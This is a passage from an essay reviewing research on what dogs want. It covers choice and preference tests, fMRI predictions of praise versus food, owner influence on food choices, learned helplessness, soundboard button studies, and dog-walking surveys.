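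Food preferences also differ between dogs and may not last. In *Incentive motivation in pet dogs* (2018), about 44% of the dogs preferred sausage, 31% cheese and 25% a liver treat. The researchers then let dogs choose between getting the same food every time and getting a variety. As a group, the dogs had no clear preference, but they chose variety more often in later rounds. An owner who tested a dog once and then always served the food it chose could easily miss this change.

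Dogs also don't always want what they approach first. In 12 of the trials that Isernia and colleagues ran, a dog approached its meal but ate none of it. The dog may have been checking what was there. A test that counts an approach as a choice could therefore misrepresent what a dog wants.

The most serious limit is the one Franks raised about missing options. A dog that leaves its bowl to join its owner in the garage might have preferred to go for a walk, and the result would not show it. Experimenters could partly address this by adding a third option, such as an open door to the garden. If the dog went out, that would show that neither of the other options was enough to keep it there, though the experimenter would still have chosen all three options.

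A ranking can, however, test a specific claim about what dogs value. The imaginary dog in the previous section gets her food without doing anything for it, and someone might object that she would rather earn it. Many animals will work for food while identical food is freely available, which psychologists call contrafreeloading. In *Domestic pet dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) do not show a preference to contrafreeload*, Rothkoff, Feng and Byosiere (2024) found that pet dogs were willing to do this but did not prefer it. This is weak evidence against the objection, but it doesn't show whether she would like to choose *what* she eats, or when.

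### Scanning dogs before they choose

A preference that lasts only as long as a test would be weak evidence of what a dog wants. Cook, Prichard, Spivak and Berns (2016) looked for more stable preferences in *Awake Canine fMRI Predicts Dogs' Preference for Praise vs Food*. They had trained 15 dogs to lie still, awake and unrestrained, in a scanner that tracks changes in blood oxygen in the brain. They measured activity in the ventral caudate, a region that responds when an animal expects a reward.

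The dogs first learned that one object meant food was coming, another meant praise from their owner, and a third meant nothing. In 13 of the 15 dogs, the caudate responded to the praise object about as strongly as to the food object, or more strongly. The researchers then withheld the praise on some trials. In dogs that had responded more to the praise object, the caudate response also differed more between trials with praise and trials without it.

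Outside the scanner, each dog repeatedly chose between two arms of a Y-shaped maze, one leading to a bowl of food and the other to its owner. A dog's relative response to the two objects strongly predicted its choices. Most dogs sometimes chose the food and sometimes their owner, but Emory University's *A dog's dilemma* (2016) describes a terrier mix named Ozzie who chose the food every time.

The 13 dogs include those that responded about equally to praise and food, so the many news stories reporting that dogs prefer praise overstated the result. The more interesting finding is that the dogs' responses in the scanner matched their choices in the maze. A habit of turning left could produce a run of identical choices in a maze, but not a matching response to a toy in a scanner. The dogs' choices seem to reflect how much each dog values food and its owner.

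It is less clear how far this extends to other dogs. Dogs that will lie still in a loud scanner to please someone may be unusually keen on praise, and their training may have taught them to value it. This difference would help explain why praise did so badly in 2015. The scans are also an imprecise measure. An earlier experiment, reported in *Replicability and Heterogeneity of Awake Unrestrained Canine fMRI Responses* (Berns, Brooks and Spivak, 2013), found a stronger caudate response to a hand signal for food than to one for no food in only 8 of 13 dogs, though the other five presumably liked food too. So if a dog's scan and its behaviour disagreed, it would be unwise to trust the scan.

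### Attachment to an owner the dog did not pick

Dogs get more from their owners than petting. Topál and colleagues (1998) adapted the Strange Situation, which the psychologist Mary Ainsworth designed to study how infants relate to their mothers. They brought 51 dogs and their owners to an unfamiliar room, where the owner and a stranger came and went in short episodes. The dogs tended to play and explore more when the owner was there, and they greeted the returning owner more warmly than the stranger. Psychologists call a person who has this effect a secure base, because the infant or dog explores from and returns to that person.

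Isernia and colleagues review the later tests, most of which agree, although in one the dogs explored just as much with a stranger as with their owner. They also describe an older experiment in which puppies spent more time with a soft cloth "mother" than with a wire one, even when the wire one had fed them. So a dog's attachment is probably not just a liking for whoever feeds it.

How strongly dogs prefer their owners depends on where they are. Feuerbacher and Wynne (2017), in *Dogs don't always prefer their owners*, let dogs choose between being petted by their owner and by a stranger. According to Scientific American's *Do Dogs Always Prefer Their Owners*, dogs in an unfamiliar room gave their owner almost 80% of their interaction time, but in a familiar place they gave the owner about 30% and the stranger 70%. A dog at home may feel secure enough to be curious about a visitor, and someone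 who tested it only there might conclude that it would be happy to change owners.

Dogs also form attachments quickly. In the same research, shelter dogs preferred one stranger to another about as strongly as pet dogs in an unfamiliar place preferred their owners. Do You Believe in Dog's *Is your dog social butterfly* (2018) reports that other researchers saw the first signs of attachment in shelter dogs after three ten-minute meetings with a person.

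If half an hour is enough for a dog to form an attachment, then its devotion to its owner is poor evidence that it would have picked that owner over others, because it could have become just as devoted to the family next door. The attachment is still real, and it gives the dog a strong desire of its own to be near this particular person when it is frightened. Attachment tests provide evidence of that desire, but they don't let dogs choose a home.

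### When a person favours the smaller portion

Owners set the options and are usually in the room while the dog decides. In *Is your choice my choice?*, Prato-Previde, Marshall-Pescini and Valsecchi (2008) tested whether owners influenced the food choices of 54 pet dogs. When choosing on their own, the dogs picked a large portion over a small one more often than not. They picked the large portion significantly less often after watching their owner show enthusiasm for the small one. The owner's influence was greater when both portions were small, so that the dog lost no food by following the owner.

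In *Are dogs (Canis familiaris) misled more by their owners than by strangers* (2011), the same three researchers found that a friendly stranger swayed dogs' choices as much as their owner did, even towards a single dry pellet instead of eight slices of sausage. But in a later experiment by Tan and colleagues, described in the Psychonomic Society's *#caninecog*, dogs relied more on their owner's signals than on those of a completely unknown person.

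What exactly sways the dogs? Marshall-Pescini, Passalacqua and colleagues (2012), in *Do Dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) Make Counterproductive Choices*, took the demonstration apart. They recruited 149 dogs, analysed 137 and divided them into nine groups. Every dog chose between one piece of food and six, and most groups first saw something happen to the single piece:

- A hidden person lifted it with a fishing rod and dropped it with a plop. This did not put dogs off the larger portion.
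- A person crouched beside it and stared at it. These dogs chose the larger portion *more* often than before, as did dogs that saw no demonstration and simply got more practice.
- A person crouched and either praised the food warmly, or looked back and forth between it and the dog. Neither had a clear effect, though doing both together had a mild one.
- A person moved an empty hand from the plate to their mouth. This had no clear effect either.
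- A person picked up the food and held it to their mouth. Dogs now chose the larger portion less often, with or without the talking and looking.

Dogs watched an empty hand about as much as a hand that held food, but only the hand with food changed their choices, so handling the food probably does more than draw their attention. Marshall-Pescini and colleagues suggest that dogs may take the handled piece as the one meant for them, and that they may respond to an action that looks intentional. *Human Expressions of Object Preference Affect Dogs' Perceptual Focus* (2020) found that when people showed a liking for an object instead of food, dogs paid attention to it but did not change what they did.

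Recent attention from its owner can also affect a dog's choice. In *Social Stimulation by the Owner Increases Dogs' (Canis familiaris) Social Susceptibility*, Kis, Bolló and colleagues (2022) asked some owners to stroke and play with their dogs for ten minutes and others to ignore them. Each dog then chose between a plate with one pellet, which an experimenter praised, and a plate with eight. Dogs that had just had their owner's attention chose the single pellet more often than dogs that had been ignored, but the earlier attention made no difference when the experimenter made eye contact. When the team retested 32 of the dogs, a nasal spray of oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding, had a similar effect to the owner's attention.

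In the 2024 experiment by Kis and colleagues, pet dogs that had received their owner's attention switched to the smaller portion in an average of 2.25 of their six choices. Dogs that their owner had ignored did so in about 0.8. Individual dogs varied widely, and at least one gave up the larger portion on all six trials.

Some of this influence acts on an already weak preference for more food. Only 73% of the dogs in the 2012 experiment chose six pieces over one on at least four of six undisturbed trials. In 2022 the researchers excluded 33 of 115 dogs, nearly all because they did not reliably prefer eight pellets to one. *Continuous or discrete magnitudes* (2025), which compared cats, dogs and humans, found that dogs did not reliably choose the larger amount even in its simplest tests. A weak preference for more food can't explain why a dog would give up sausage, though.

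### Whether a swayed preference is the dog's own

The second condition for a meaningful choice is that the dog's own wants decide between the options. A dog that follows its owner to the smaller portion may still meet this condition, depending on how the owner's influence works. People who order a dish because a friend praised it are still choosing their dinner.

The dog may like doing things with people, and joining in with this person may appeal to it more than five extra pieces of food. In that case it is choosing what it wants, and the experimenter has measured something other than appetite. Alternatively, the dog may take the person's action as an instruction about which plate it may have. It would then be obeying, and its choice would reveal almost nothing about which plate it would like. The effect of the owner's attention fits the first explanation slightly better, but ten minutes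 of eye contact may also make a dog more willing to take instructions.

Researchers could test whether the dog was responding to the person or had acquired a new preference by offering the same plates again with the person out of sight. A dog that goes straight back to the larger portion was responding to the person and has kept its old food preference, while one that keeps choosing the smaller portion has acquired a new preference. That preference would still be the dog's own even though it came from someone else, since most people acquire their tastes that way too.

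Someone is usually watching when a household dog makes a choice. If an owner pats one of two beds and the dog lies on it, the owner has learned little about which bed the dog prefers, because the dog may be responding to the pat. A better test is to put both beds down, leave the room and see where the dog is an hour later.

### Dogs that could not stop a shock

All of these tests depend on the dog still acting on what it wants. The helpless dogs in Seligman and Maier's 1967 experiments had stopped doing so. Eight dogs, each strapped into a hammock, could end each of 64 shocks by pressing a panel with their heads. Another eight got the same shocks, but pressing the panel did nothing. A third group got no shocks at this stage.

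A day later, the experimenters put each dog in a box where it could escape a shock by jumping over a low barrier. Six of the eight dogs whose panel had done nothing failed to escape on at least nine of ten trials. None of the dogs that had been able to stop the earlier shocks failed that often.

Seligman and Maier concluded that the helpless dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered. Almost fifty years later, they reversed this conclusion in *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (2016). Drawing on brain studies, mostly in rats, they argued that passivity is an unlearned reaction to prolonged bad events. What an animal learns is that it *does* have control. When it detects control, part of the prefrontal cortex suppresses the passive reaction, which protects the animal when it later meets something it cannot control.

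The 1967 findings still stand under the revised theory, but it changes what an owner should look for. The original theory implied that a dog was safe as long as nobody taught it that its efforts were useless, whereas the revised theory implies that it also needs some experience of its efforts working. The 1967 experiments hint at this, because dogs that had first learned to escape in the box kept trying even after a series of shocks they could not stop. But a dull week at home is very different from 64 shocks, and lying on the rug is not enough to diagnose a dog with learned helplessness.

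### Control over pleasant things

For a well-kept dog, the more relevant question is whether control matters when everything that happens to it is nice. Englund and Cronin describe an experiment in which small monkeys called marmosets seemed better off with extra light and heat, and better off again when they could switch these on and off themselves. They also describe polar bears that paced less and played more when given access to a private den, though the bears hardly used it.

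McGowan, Rehn and colleagues (2014), in *Positive affect and learning*, taught 12 beagles to operate various devices and then tested them in matched pairs. One dog got access to food, a person or another dog as soon as it worked its device. Its partner got the same reward after the same delay, whatever it did. The dogs later swapped roles, so each could be compared with itself. Dogs that controlled the reward wagged their tails more and were more active, while dogs that had to wait showed signs of frustration, such as chewing the device.

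This finding bears directly on the imaginary dog, who gets everything she wants and controls none of it. The beagles got the same rewards at the same times, yet control still affected their behavior. The comparison is imperfect because the waiting beagles couldn't tell when the reward would come, whereas the imaginary dog eats and walks at the same hour every day. The beagles had also learned elsewhere that devices work, so they may have been frustrated that this one didn't. A dog that has never controlled anything may have no such expectation, although Maier and Seligman's revised theory offers little reassurance about that.

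*Let me sniff!* (Duranton and Horowitz, 2019) used a judgement bias test to study something an ordinary owner could do. In this test, a dog learns that a bowl in one place contains food and a bowl in another place is empty. The experimenter then puts a bowl somewhere in between and times how quickly the dog approaches. A dog that hurries over seems to expect food, which researchers treat as a sign of optimism.

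Twenty pet dogs took the test before and after two weeks of practising an activity with their owners. Ten did nosework (searching for something by smell) and ten did heelwork (walking closely at the owner's side). Both activities involved movement and rewards. After the two weeks, only the nosework dogs approached the uncertain bowl faster than before.

Duranton and Horowitz point out that nosework lets a dog use its nose more and also gives it more autonomy, since the dog decides where to search. Either could explain the result, and so could the habit of hunting for hidden food, which might make any dog quicker to check a bowl that might be empty. A further experiment could separate the effects of sniffing and autonomy by giving all the dogs equal time to sniff but letting only half of them choose where, while owners led the rest.

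## Experiments and records of dogs telling people what they want

Unlike a dog in a choice test, a dog at home can ask for something nobody has offered, by standing at a door or dropping a ball on someone's foot. Such a request might reveal a want that a test with two bowls would not detect. But it works only if a person understands it, and people can easily read a meaning into a dog's behaviour that isn't there.

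### Showing a person where food is

Dogs make some requests without special training. Miklósi, Polgárdi and Topál (2000), in *Intentional behaviour in dog-human communication*, let dogs watch someone hide food or a favourite toy out of their reach. The owner then came in without knowing where it was. *Effect of shared information and owner behavior on showing in dogs* explains that the owner tried to find it with the dog's help.

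A hungry dog might look at hidden food, and a friendly one at its owner, without communicating anything. Miklósi and colleagues therefore also observed dogs with the hidden object but no owner, and with the owner but nothing hidden. Dogs looked at their owner more when something was hidden, and at the hiding place more when their owner was there. When both were present, dogs also looked from one to the other within two seconds, which the researchers called gaze alternation. They concluded that dogs may be able to "show", meaning to get someone's attention and direct it to something else.

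This could still be a habit, since most pet dogs have had plenty of chances to learn that looking at a person and then at a treat produces the treat. *Showing—intentional communication—in dogs (Canis familiaris)* (Heberlein, Oberliessen and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested whether dogs adjust to what the person knows. An experimenter hid sausage in one of three boxes hanging 170 cm above the ground while the dog watched. The owner either watched too from the entrance or waited outside. For the next minute the owner sat in the room and did nothing.

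The 21 dogs showed their owner which box held the hidden item more often when the owner had not seen it being hidden. Excitement at the owner's return probably doesn't explain this, because the dogs didn't show the empty boxes more often and looked at the boxes about the same number of times in total. Owners had rewarded the dogs for looking at boxes before the test, which could explain why the dogs showed boxes at all, but not why they showed the right one more often when the owner needed the information.

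In a second experiment, 23 dogs met one woman who always gave them the sausage and another who always ate it herself. They showed the food more to the woman who shared, so their signalling depended on who was with them. Heberlein and colleagues think the dogs understood what each woman intended to do, although the dogs may simply have learned which woman would give them food.

Dogs seem to show people things mainly for their own benefit. Kaminski, Neumann and colleagues (2011), in *Dogs, Canis familiaris, communicate with humans to request but not to inform*, found that dogs indicated an object's location more often when they wanted the object themselves. This makes a dog's showing behaviour better evidence of what the dog wants.

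### Gestures that owners filmed at home

Worsley and O’Hara (2018), in *Cross-species referential signalling events in domestic dogs (Canis familiaris)*, studied everyday requests by asking the owners of 37 dogs to film them. The researchers were looking for referential gestures, which are movements that direct someone's attention to a particular thing. A movement had to meet five criteria:

1. The dog directs it at an object, a place or a part of its own body.
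2. It can't bring about the result mechanically. Pawing at a closed door qualifies because pawing doesn't open the door.
3. The dog aims it at someone who could respond.
4. That person responds voluntarily.
5. The dog shows signs of making it intentionally.

To judge whether a gesture was intentional, the researchers asked whether the dog was pursuing a goal, had an audience and waited for a response. A dog gesturing intentionally should repeat the gesture or try another if it gets no response, and stop once it has what it apparently wanted.

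The dogs used 19 such gestures in 242 bouts of communication. They were asking for a scratch, food or drink, a toy, or for someone to open a door. Of 1,136 instances, 1,016 met all five criteria. The most common gesture was turning the head back and forth, usually between a person and the thing the dog seemed to want, and 35 of the 37 dogs did it.

Dogs used some of these gestures for only one kind of request, such as rolling over to ask for a scratch. But they used 11 of the 19 for more than one kind, and they pawed and nosed at things for all four kinds. An owner has to work out what a paw on the knee means from where the dog is, what time it is and what the dog looks at next.

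Owners seem fairly consistent in interpreting what their dogs want. Those who labelled their own footage gave the same goal as the researchers 97.6% of the time. This shows that people interpret dogs alike, but they could all be wrong. The researchers inferred a dog's goal partly from what made it stop asking, which is sensible but can mislead. A dog that wanted a walk may accept a biscuit and lie down, and its owner may then conclude that it was hungry.

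The videos also can't show how often requests fail. Owners are unlikely to have filmed requests they didn't recognise, and a gesture that nobody answered would not have met the fourth criterion. Filming did make owners slow to respond, which was useful because the dogs then kept going or tried something else, as one would expect if they were asking for something. Worsley and O'Hara attributed the dog's persistence to this delay in 218 of the 242 bouts.

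### How dogs learn to use buttons

A soundboard, a set of buttons that each play a recorded word when pressed, might remove some of the guesswork about what a dog wants. A dog that wants to go out can press "outside" instead of pawing at its owner. *Exploring Dog Agency* (Verstraete, 2026) traces the trend of using these buttons with dogs to 2018, when Christina Hunger introduced them to her dog Stella. Browning and Veit see promise in such devices because they give animals ways to express preferences beyond their natural ones.

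Owners usually teach the buttons by "modelling". They repeatedly press "outside" and then open the door, until the dog tries the button itself. After that, they open the door whenever the dog presses the button, even by accident, so a dog could gain some control over its day before it understands any words.

Before these soundboards became popular, a professional trainer taught a dog named Sofia to request walks, play and other things by pressing keys. Researchers had much less evidence about dogs trained by ordinary owners. A dog might know what happens after a button is pressed without using the button to ask for anything, so a team led from the University of California San Diego tested dogs' responses to words separately from their own button presses.

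### Whether dogs respond to the words alone

An owner who presses "play" may already be glancing at the toy box, and the dog may respond to the glance instead of the button. The standard example of this problem is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unintentional movements. In *How do soundboard-trained dogs respond to human button presses?*, Bastos, Evenson and colleagues (2024) took great care to remove such cues.

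Researchers visited 30 dogs at home. One researcher covered the buttons for "outside", "play" and a food word with coloured stickers, and added a button for a nonsense word, "daxing". A second researcher, who didn't know which colour hid which word, pressed a button while music in her headphones drowned out the recording. The owner sat in the room wearing a sleep mask and headphones. For the next minute nobody interacted with the dog. Later, people who didn't know which word the dog had heard watched the video, with the humans blacked out, and recorded whether the dog turned to the door, the toys or the food bowl.

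In a second experiment, the owners of another 29 dogs ran the trials themselves, wearing mirrored sunglasses. They pressed each button once and spoke each word once, on separate occasions.

Across both experiments, the odds of toy-directed behaviour were about seven times higher after a play word than the average across the three familiar words. The odds of door-directed behaviour rose by about the same factor after an "outside" word. Food words had no clear effect, possibly because the dogs had eaten or didn't expect a meal at that hour. Despite the increases for play and "outside" words, Bastos and colleagues describe appropriate responses as only slightly more frequent than chance, and compare the dogs' accuracy to that of dogs following a pointing finger.

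It is less clear what the dogs were responding to. Higaki, Faragó and colleagues (2025), in *Sound quality impacts dogs’ ability to recognize and respond to playback words*, object that the buttons never changed places, so a dog could have learned that a press in one corner of the board means the door will open. Bastos and colleagues had already reported that dogs responded much the same to spoken words, which have no place on the board. But the owners knew which words they were saying and could have cued the dogs despite wearing sunglasses. The blinded experiment used only buttons in fixed places. Repeating it with shuffled buttons would help show whether dogs respond to a button's sound or its position.

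Higaki and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that dogs hear a button as their owner's voice. They tested 17 dogs that reliably obeyed three spoken cues, such as "spin". The dogs did best when the owner spoke, worse when a loudspeaker played a recording of the owner, and worst when a commercial dog button played it. The button lost much of the sound below 1,000 hertz and nearly everything above 5,000. Having the owner mouth the words along with the recording made no difference.

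A dog could learn the sound of a button from scratch, as it learns the sound of a tin opener. But it wouldn't need the sound to make a request. It would only need to know that pressing this button gets the door open, and it could recognise the button by its location. Sound quality matters much more for the popular claim that dogs with soundboards are using human words.

### Whether two-button presses beat chance

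Many owners report that their dogs press two or more buttons in a row, and some take these sequences for phrases. *Soundboard-trained dogs produce non-accidental, non-random and non-imitative two-button combinations* (Bastos, Houghton and colleagues, 2024) analysed records covering 152 dogs over 21 months. Owners had used a mobile app to log 194,901 soundboard interactions by their dogs and 65,682 of their own. About 29% of the dogs' interactions involved more than one button.

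Some pairs of buttons will recur even if a dog presses at random. A dog with ten buttons can produce 100 ordered pairs, counting the same button pressed twice. If it is equally likely to press any button and its owner logs 200 two-button sequences, each pair should occur about twice on average. But around 13 pairs will never appear, and about five will appear five times or more. If one of these frequent pairs is "outside" followed by "ball", the owner may believe that the dog has invented a phrase.

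Favourite buttons make this much worse. Suppose the same dog presses "outside" 40% of the time and "treat" 30% of the time, with each press independent of the last. The two buttons will occur together, in either order, about 48 times in 200 sequences, compared with about four times if the dog used ten buttons equally often. The pair is more common only because the dog likes going outside and eating treats, not because it is combining the buttons.

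A convincing analysis therefore has to compare how often each pair of buttons occurs with how often the popularity of the two buttons alone would produce it. Bastos and colleagues used two methods that differ on this point. In one, they drew a network for each dog, with a line between any two buttons the dog had ever pressed in succession, regardless of order or frequency. They then generated 1,000 random networks with the same number of buttons and lines. Unlike the random networks, most of the real ones had a few "hub" buttons linked to many others that were not linked to each other.

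This comparison doesn't control for how often dogs press each button. A dog that presses "outside" along with whatever else it touches would produce a hub in the network, so favourite buttons alone could explain the result. The networks are good evidence that most of these dogs weren't pressing all their buttons indiscriminately, but not that dogs put words together.

The other method is meant to correct for popularity. It covered the 16 concepts found on the most soundboards, and its statistical model included the product of the two buttons' individual probabilities. Some pairs still occurred more often than expected, including food and play, which occurred about one and a half times as often.

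This correction may not work as intended, because the printed formula uses the product of two probabilities and not its logarithm. Models of this type normally work with the logarithm of a count, so the product should also enter as a logarithm. The product is usually a very small number, so entering it directly would hardly correct for popularity. The researchers may have taken the logarithm before running the model, in which case the correction is sound.

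"Want" and the dog's own name formed one of the most frequent pairs, although dogs rarely pressed either button compared with others, so the popularity of individual buttons can't easily explain the pair. Owners may have taught it by pressing the two buttons together. Federico Rossano, who led the research, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) that imitation of training is one possible cause of non-random pressing, but he thought it unlikely to be the main one because how often owners pressed a button was a poor predictor of how often their dogs did.

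The pairs are also not much like phrases. Besides "food" with "play", the examples of unusually frequent pairs are "go outside" with "other" and "help" with "other", where "other" is a category for miscellaneous words. "Now" and "want" occurred together less often than predicted, though an impatient dog might be expected to combine them. A dog that presses "food" and then "play" may be asking for two things it likes, or trying a second button because the first didn't work.

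UC San Diego's publicity article *Dogs Use Two-Word Button Combos to Communicate, Study Shows* presents the combinations as apparent requests for specific things, such as "outside" with "potty". Bastos and colleagues are more cautious, writing that questions remain about whether dogs understand the labels. Several dogs in the sample also pressed buttons more or less at random, so even if the others were making requests, not every dog with a soundboard does.

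### Who logs the presses, and who prompts them

The 152 dogs analyzed were unusually keen. Higaki and colleagues report that nearly 2,000 participants have joined the wider project, but they analyzed only dogs with at least 200 logged interactions. This cutoff mostly excluded dogs that lost interest and owners who gave up. The results may show what a motivated dog can do in a patient household, but they are a poor guide to what an average dog would do with a soundboard.

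The owners also decided what to record. The researchers asked them to log every press, but acknowledge that owners might be more likely to log interesting ones. They doubt that this could create the same favourite pairs across many homes, since owners differ in what they find interesting. But owners share a language, and probably many ideas about what a dog might want to tell them. If owners left out thousands of presses that made no sense, the logged ones would look more meaningful than the dogs' actual behaviour. The team has begun collecting continuous video from some homes, which should show how much is missing.

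Some of the researchers had a commercial interest. Two of the researchers behind the two-button analysis had consulted for CleverPet, which sells the FluentPet buttons, and a third worked there. The data came from the company's app, and FluentPet is also listed as an affiliation on the word-response experiments. These ties are a reason to want independent replication, but not to dismiss the findings. The team registered its plans in advance, published its analysis code, and used stricter blinding in the home visits than most experiments on dogs do.

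Cueing is a bigger problem in daily life than it was in those visits. *Talking Dogs* describes a video in which a dog presses "mad" and its trainer explains that the pool is broken. The dog moves slowly, stands steadily and shows no obvious sign of anger. Without the trainer's explanation, a viewer would not connect the press with the pool. The trainer also presses buttons with a hand and a leg, which encourages the dog to join in. Owners can influence which plate of food a dog picks, so they could presumably influence which button it presses.

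Such stories are especially easy to construct when the words are abstract. McGill Office for Science and Society's *The Dogs That Speak* recounts how Bunny, a sheepadoodle famous on social media, looked out of the window after wildfire smoke had cleared, pressed "is" and looked at her owner. A person can complete that sentence in many ways. "Outside" is much easier to check, because the owner can open the door and see whether the dog goes out.

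### An owner-chosen vocabulary

Even a dog that used every button perfectly could ask only for what its owner had thought of. The researchers let owners choose the words, and the owners mostly chose words for things they already did with their dogs. This is another form of the menu problem in the choice tests. A dog can't use the board to end a grooming session if it has no "stop" button, or to ask for a visit from the neighbour's dog if it has no button for that dog.

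Buttons are more precise than gestures and better for things that are out of sight, such as a walk in the park, but they are limited to the words someone has recorded. A dog can also show what it wants by standing by the garden gate, leading someone to a cupboard or rolling over beneath a hand. An owner who pays attention only to the board could therefore understand less of what the dog wants. Verstraete found that soundboard owners stressed reading body language, and some thought the buttons had made them better at it.

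A dog that often uses a board with few buttons may also give a false impression of what matters to it. If it presses "treat" twenty times a day, it may value treats highly, or "treat" may be the only button that reliably gets a person's attention. Adding buttons for other ways of getting attention would help to distinguish these explanations, although the owner would still have to think of which buttons to add.

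### What owners report about their dogs' agency

Verstraete interviewed 21 dog owners, ten of whom had soundboards, and asked about nine signs of agency, including taking initiative, making intentional choices and acting with the future in mind. The owners described dogs that asked for walks, turned down certain foods and put a paw on an arm until someone responded. Verstraete concluded that dogs have agency and that soundboards give them more opportunities to show it.

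The first conclusion needs little evidence from soundboards, because a dog that scratches at a door already has agency in the sense used here. In the interviews, one owner said that before the buttons "everything was on a routine", but that the dog could now ask for a second or third walk. When another dog's food buttons stopped working, it began pressing piano keys with its nose to get attention. If the owner described this accurately, the dog changed its method when the usual one failed, which is one of Worsley and O'Hara's signs of intention.

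Other interpretations have much weaker support. One owner believed her dog knew who it was because it never pressed the button for its own name. But many dogs in the two-button analysis did press their own names, and nobody would conclude that they lacked a sense of self. A dog may ignore its name button simply because pressing it brings no reward.

Soundboard owners gave fuller answers about their dogs' agency than the other owners did, which Verstraete attributes partly to greater awareness. But people who buy a soundboard, train a dog to use it and volunteer for an interview about it may already have been unusually interested in their dog's mind. Interviewing the same owners before and after they introduce buttons, as Verstraete suggests for future research, would help show whether the difference came from using the buttons or was there beforehand.

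Verstraete also considers the objection that the dogs are just conditioned to press buttons because pressing has brought rewards. She accepts that they may start this way, but thinks experienced dogs go beyond it when they press words such as "later" or "angry", or press buttons with nobody around, since neither earns them anything. She underestimates how much dogs value attention. An owner who hears "angry" will probably come over and talk to the dog, and may stroke it. A habit that often brings attention can also persist when nobody is there.

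If dogs learn to use the buttons through conditioning, that would undermine the claim that a dog means "angry" by pressing "angry", but not the claim that it presses "outside" to get outside. A person who learns that a switch turns on the light has also learned from the consequences, and still presses it because they want light.

### From a reliable request to a meaningful choice

A dog's request is reliable only if the dog makes it when it wants the thing and seldom otherwise. The logs can't establish this, because they record what dogs pressed but not what they wanted at the time. Bastos and colleagues suggest watching whether dogs look back at their owner after pressing a button and whether their posture fits the word. They also call for experiments that create a situation and test whether dogs press the appropriate button.

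One such experiment could compare a dog's button presses after an hour in the garden with its presses after an hour indoors, with the buttons in new places each time. The experimenter could also give the wrong response on purpose. If a dog presses "outside", receives a biscuit, eats it and presses "outside" again, it probably wanted the garden. If it settles down happily, the owner should be less confident about what "outside" means to this dog.

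A dog could pass all these tests and still have very little choice. One of the owners Verstraete interviewed sometimes answers a request with "later", and the dog lies down and waits. The owner has understood the dog and may have a good reason to refuse, but the dog hasn't decided what happens next. The dog that gets a second walk by asking has made a meaningful choice, if it wanted the walk and could have turned back.

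A dog with a flap in the back door can go out without asking anyone. Requests matter most when the owner controls the result, as with food, walks and closed doors. The dog then needs someone who can understand its request and is willing to act on it.

That includes requests to be left alone. Another owner invited her dog up for a cuddle, and the dog pressed its "later" button. She took this as a clear answer and left the dog alone. The dog might have pressed that button by chance, but by accepting the answer she left the decision to the dog. A dog with no buttons can make the same decision by walking away, if its owner doesn't follow it.

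## Studies of homes and walks: who sets the routine

An owner who responds to a dog's requests can end up arranging much of the day around the dog. It is harder to establish how much of this the dog causes, and whether a dog that changes its owner's day has any say in how the household runs.

### Which dogs get a daily walk

In *Factors associated with daily walking of dogs*, Westgarth, Christian and Christley (2015) analysed questionnaires that the owners of 276 dogs in a semi-rural part of Cheshire, England, completed in 2005. About 78% of the dogs were walked at least once a day, and owners most often reported two walks a day.

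The table shows some of the factors the researchers found to be associated with daily walking, along with the share of dogs that got a daily walk. The odds of a daily walk are the chance of getting one divided by the chance of not getting one. An odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. The ratios here are adjusted for the other factors in the researchers' model.

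| Feature | Daily walk, dogs with it | Daily walk, dogs without it | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives with another dog | 70% | 83% | 0.20 (0.09–0.46) |
| Three or more people at home | 67% | 89% | 0.30 (0.12–0.74) |
| Plays chase games | 72% | 85% | 0.36 (0.15–0.86) |
| Growls at the household | 47% | 79% | 0.29 (0.07–1.24) |
| Lies on laps | 70% | 84% | 0.41 (0.17–1.05) |
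| Lies on furniture | 80% | 74% | 2.39 (1.00–5.70) |

The number of dogs and the number of people at home are clearly associated with walking, but neither is a dog behaviour. Among the dogs' own behaviours, only chase games have an interval that clearly excludes 1. The apparently large association with growling could easily be due to chance, because only 15 dogs growled sometimes or often.

These associations also don't show what causes what. People may enjoy walks less with a dog that growls at them, or a dog that gets few walks may growl more. Westgarth and colleagues favour the first explanation, because dogs that were aggressive towards visitors or other dogs got daily walks about as often as the rest.

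They suspect that many of the dogs that play chase games dodge the lead at the end of a walk, or steal things so that someone will run after them. If so, a dog that tries to stay out longer may get fewer walks as a result. It would be influencing its owner's behaviour but not controlling it, because the effect is the opposite of what the dog wants.

### Dog owners and people without dogs

Ten years after the first survey, *Dog owners are more likely to meet physical activity guidelines* (Westgarth, Christley and colleagues, 2019) compared 191 adults who had dogs with 455 who did not, all from one Cheshire community. The median owner walked for 250 minutes a week in total, and the median non-owner for 90. About 87% of owners met the guideline of 150 minutes of moderate or vigorous activity a week, compared with 63% of non-owners.

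That gives an odds ratio of 4.1, but owners were about 1.4 times as likely to meet the guideline. The odds ratio is much larger because so few owners missed the guideline, and people often misread it as "four times as likely".

The dogs may not account for all of this, because owners were younger than non-owners, more likely to have a job and more likely to rate their own health as very good or excellent. The researchers adjusted for age, work and education, and adjusting for health as well made little difference. Everyone had the same footpaths nearby. Owners also did about as much exercise other than walking as non-owners, so they don't seem to be simply sportier.

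They could still be people who like walking. In the 2005 questionnaires, owners gave exercise as a reason for getting more than a third of the dogs. Having a dog also did not get everyone outside. Eighteen owners in the later survey never walked with their dog, and only 29% of them met the guideline, a smaller share than among people without dogs.

Most of these figures also rely on what people said about themselves. In *Association of dog ownership with accelerometer-measured physical activity and daily steps* (2021), Ballin, Antonsson and colleagues point out that people misremember their activity and like to give a good impression. To avoid these problems, 28 adults in Cheshire wore movement sensors. Those who walked dogs took about 2,000 more steps a day than those who did not, but with so few people the difference could have been due to chance.

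Six of the dog walkers went out with their dogs on some days and not on others. They took an average of 3,010 more steps on dog-walking days, though the difference ranged from 691 to 7,236. Although the sample is small, the comparison is useful because it compares each person with themselves, so a lasting fondness for walking cannot explain the difference. A bad cold or a long day at work could explain it, since either might have kept the owner from walking the dog and from walking anywhere else.

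A better design would measure people before and after they got a dog, alongside others who were still waiting for one. That would separate the effect of having a dog from the effect of being the kind of person who gets one. To find out whether the dogs prompted the walks, someone would also have to record each day whether the dog asked before the owner reached for the lead, because an owner who believes in two walks a day will go whether or not the dog asks.

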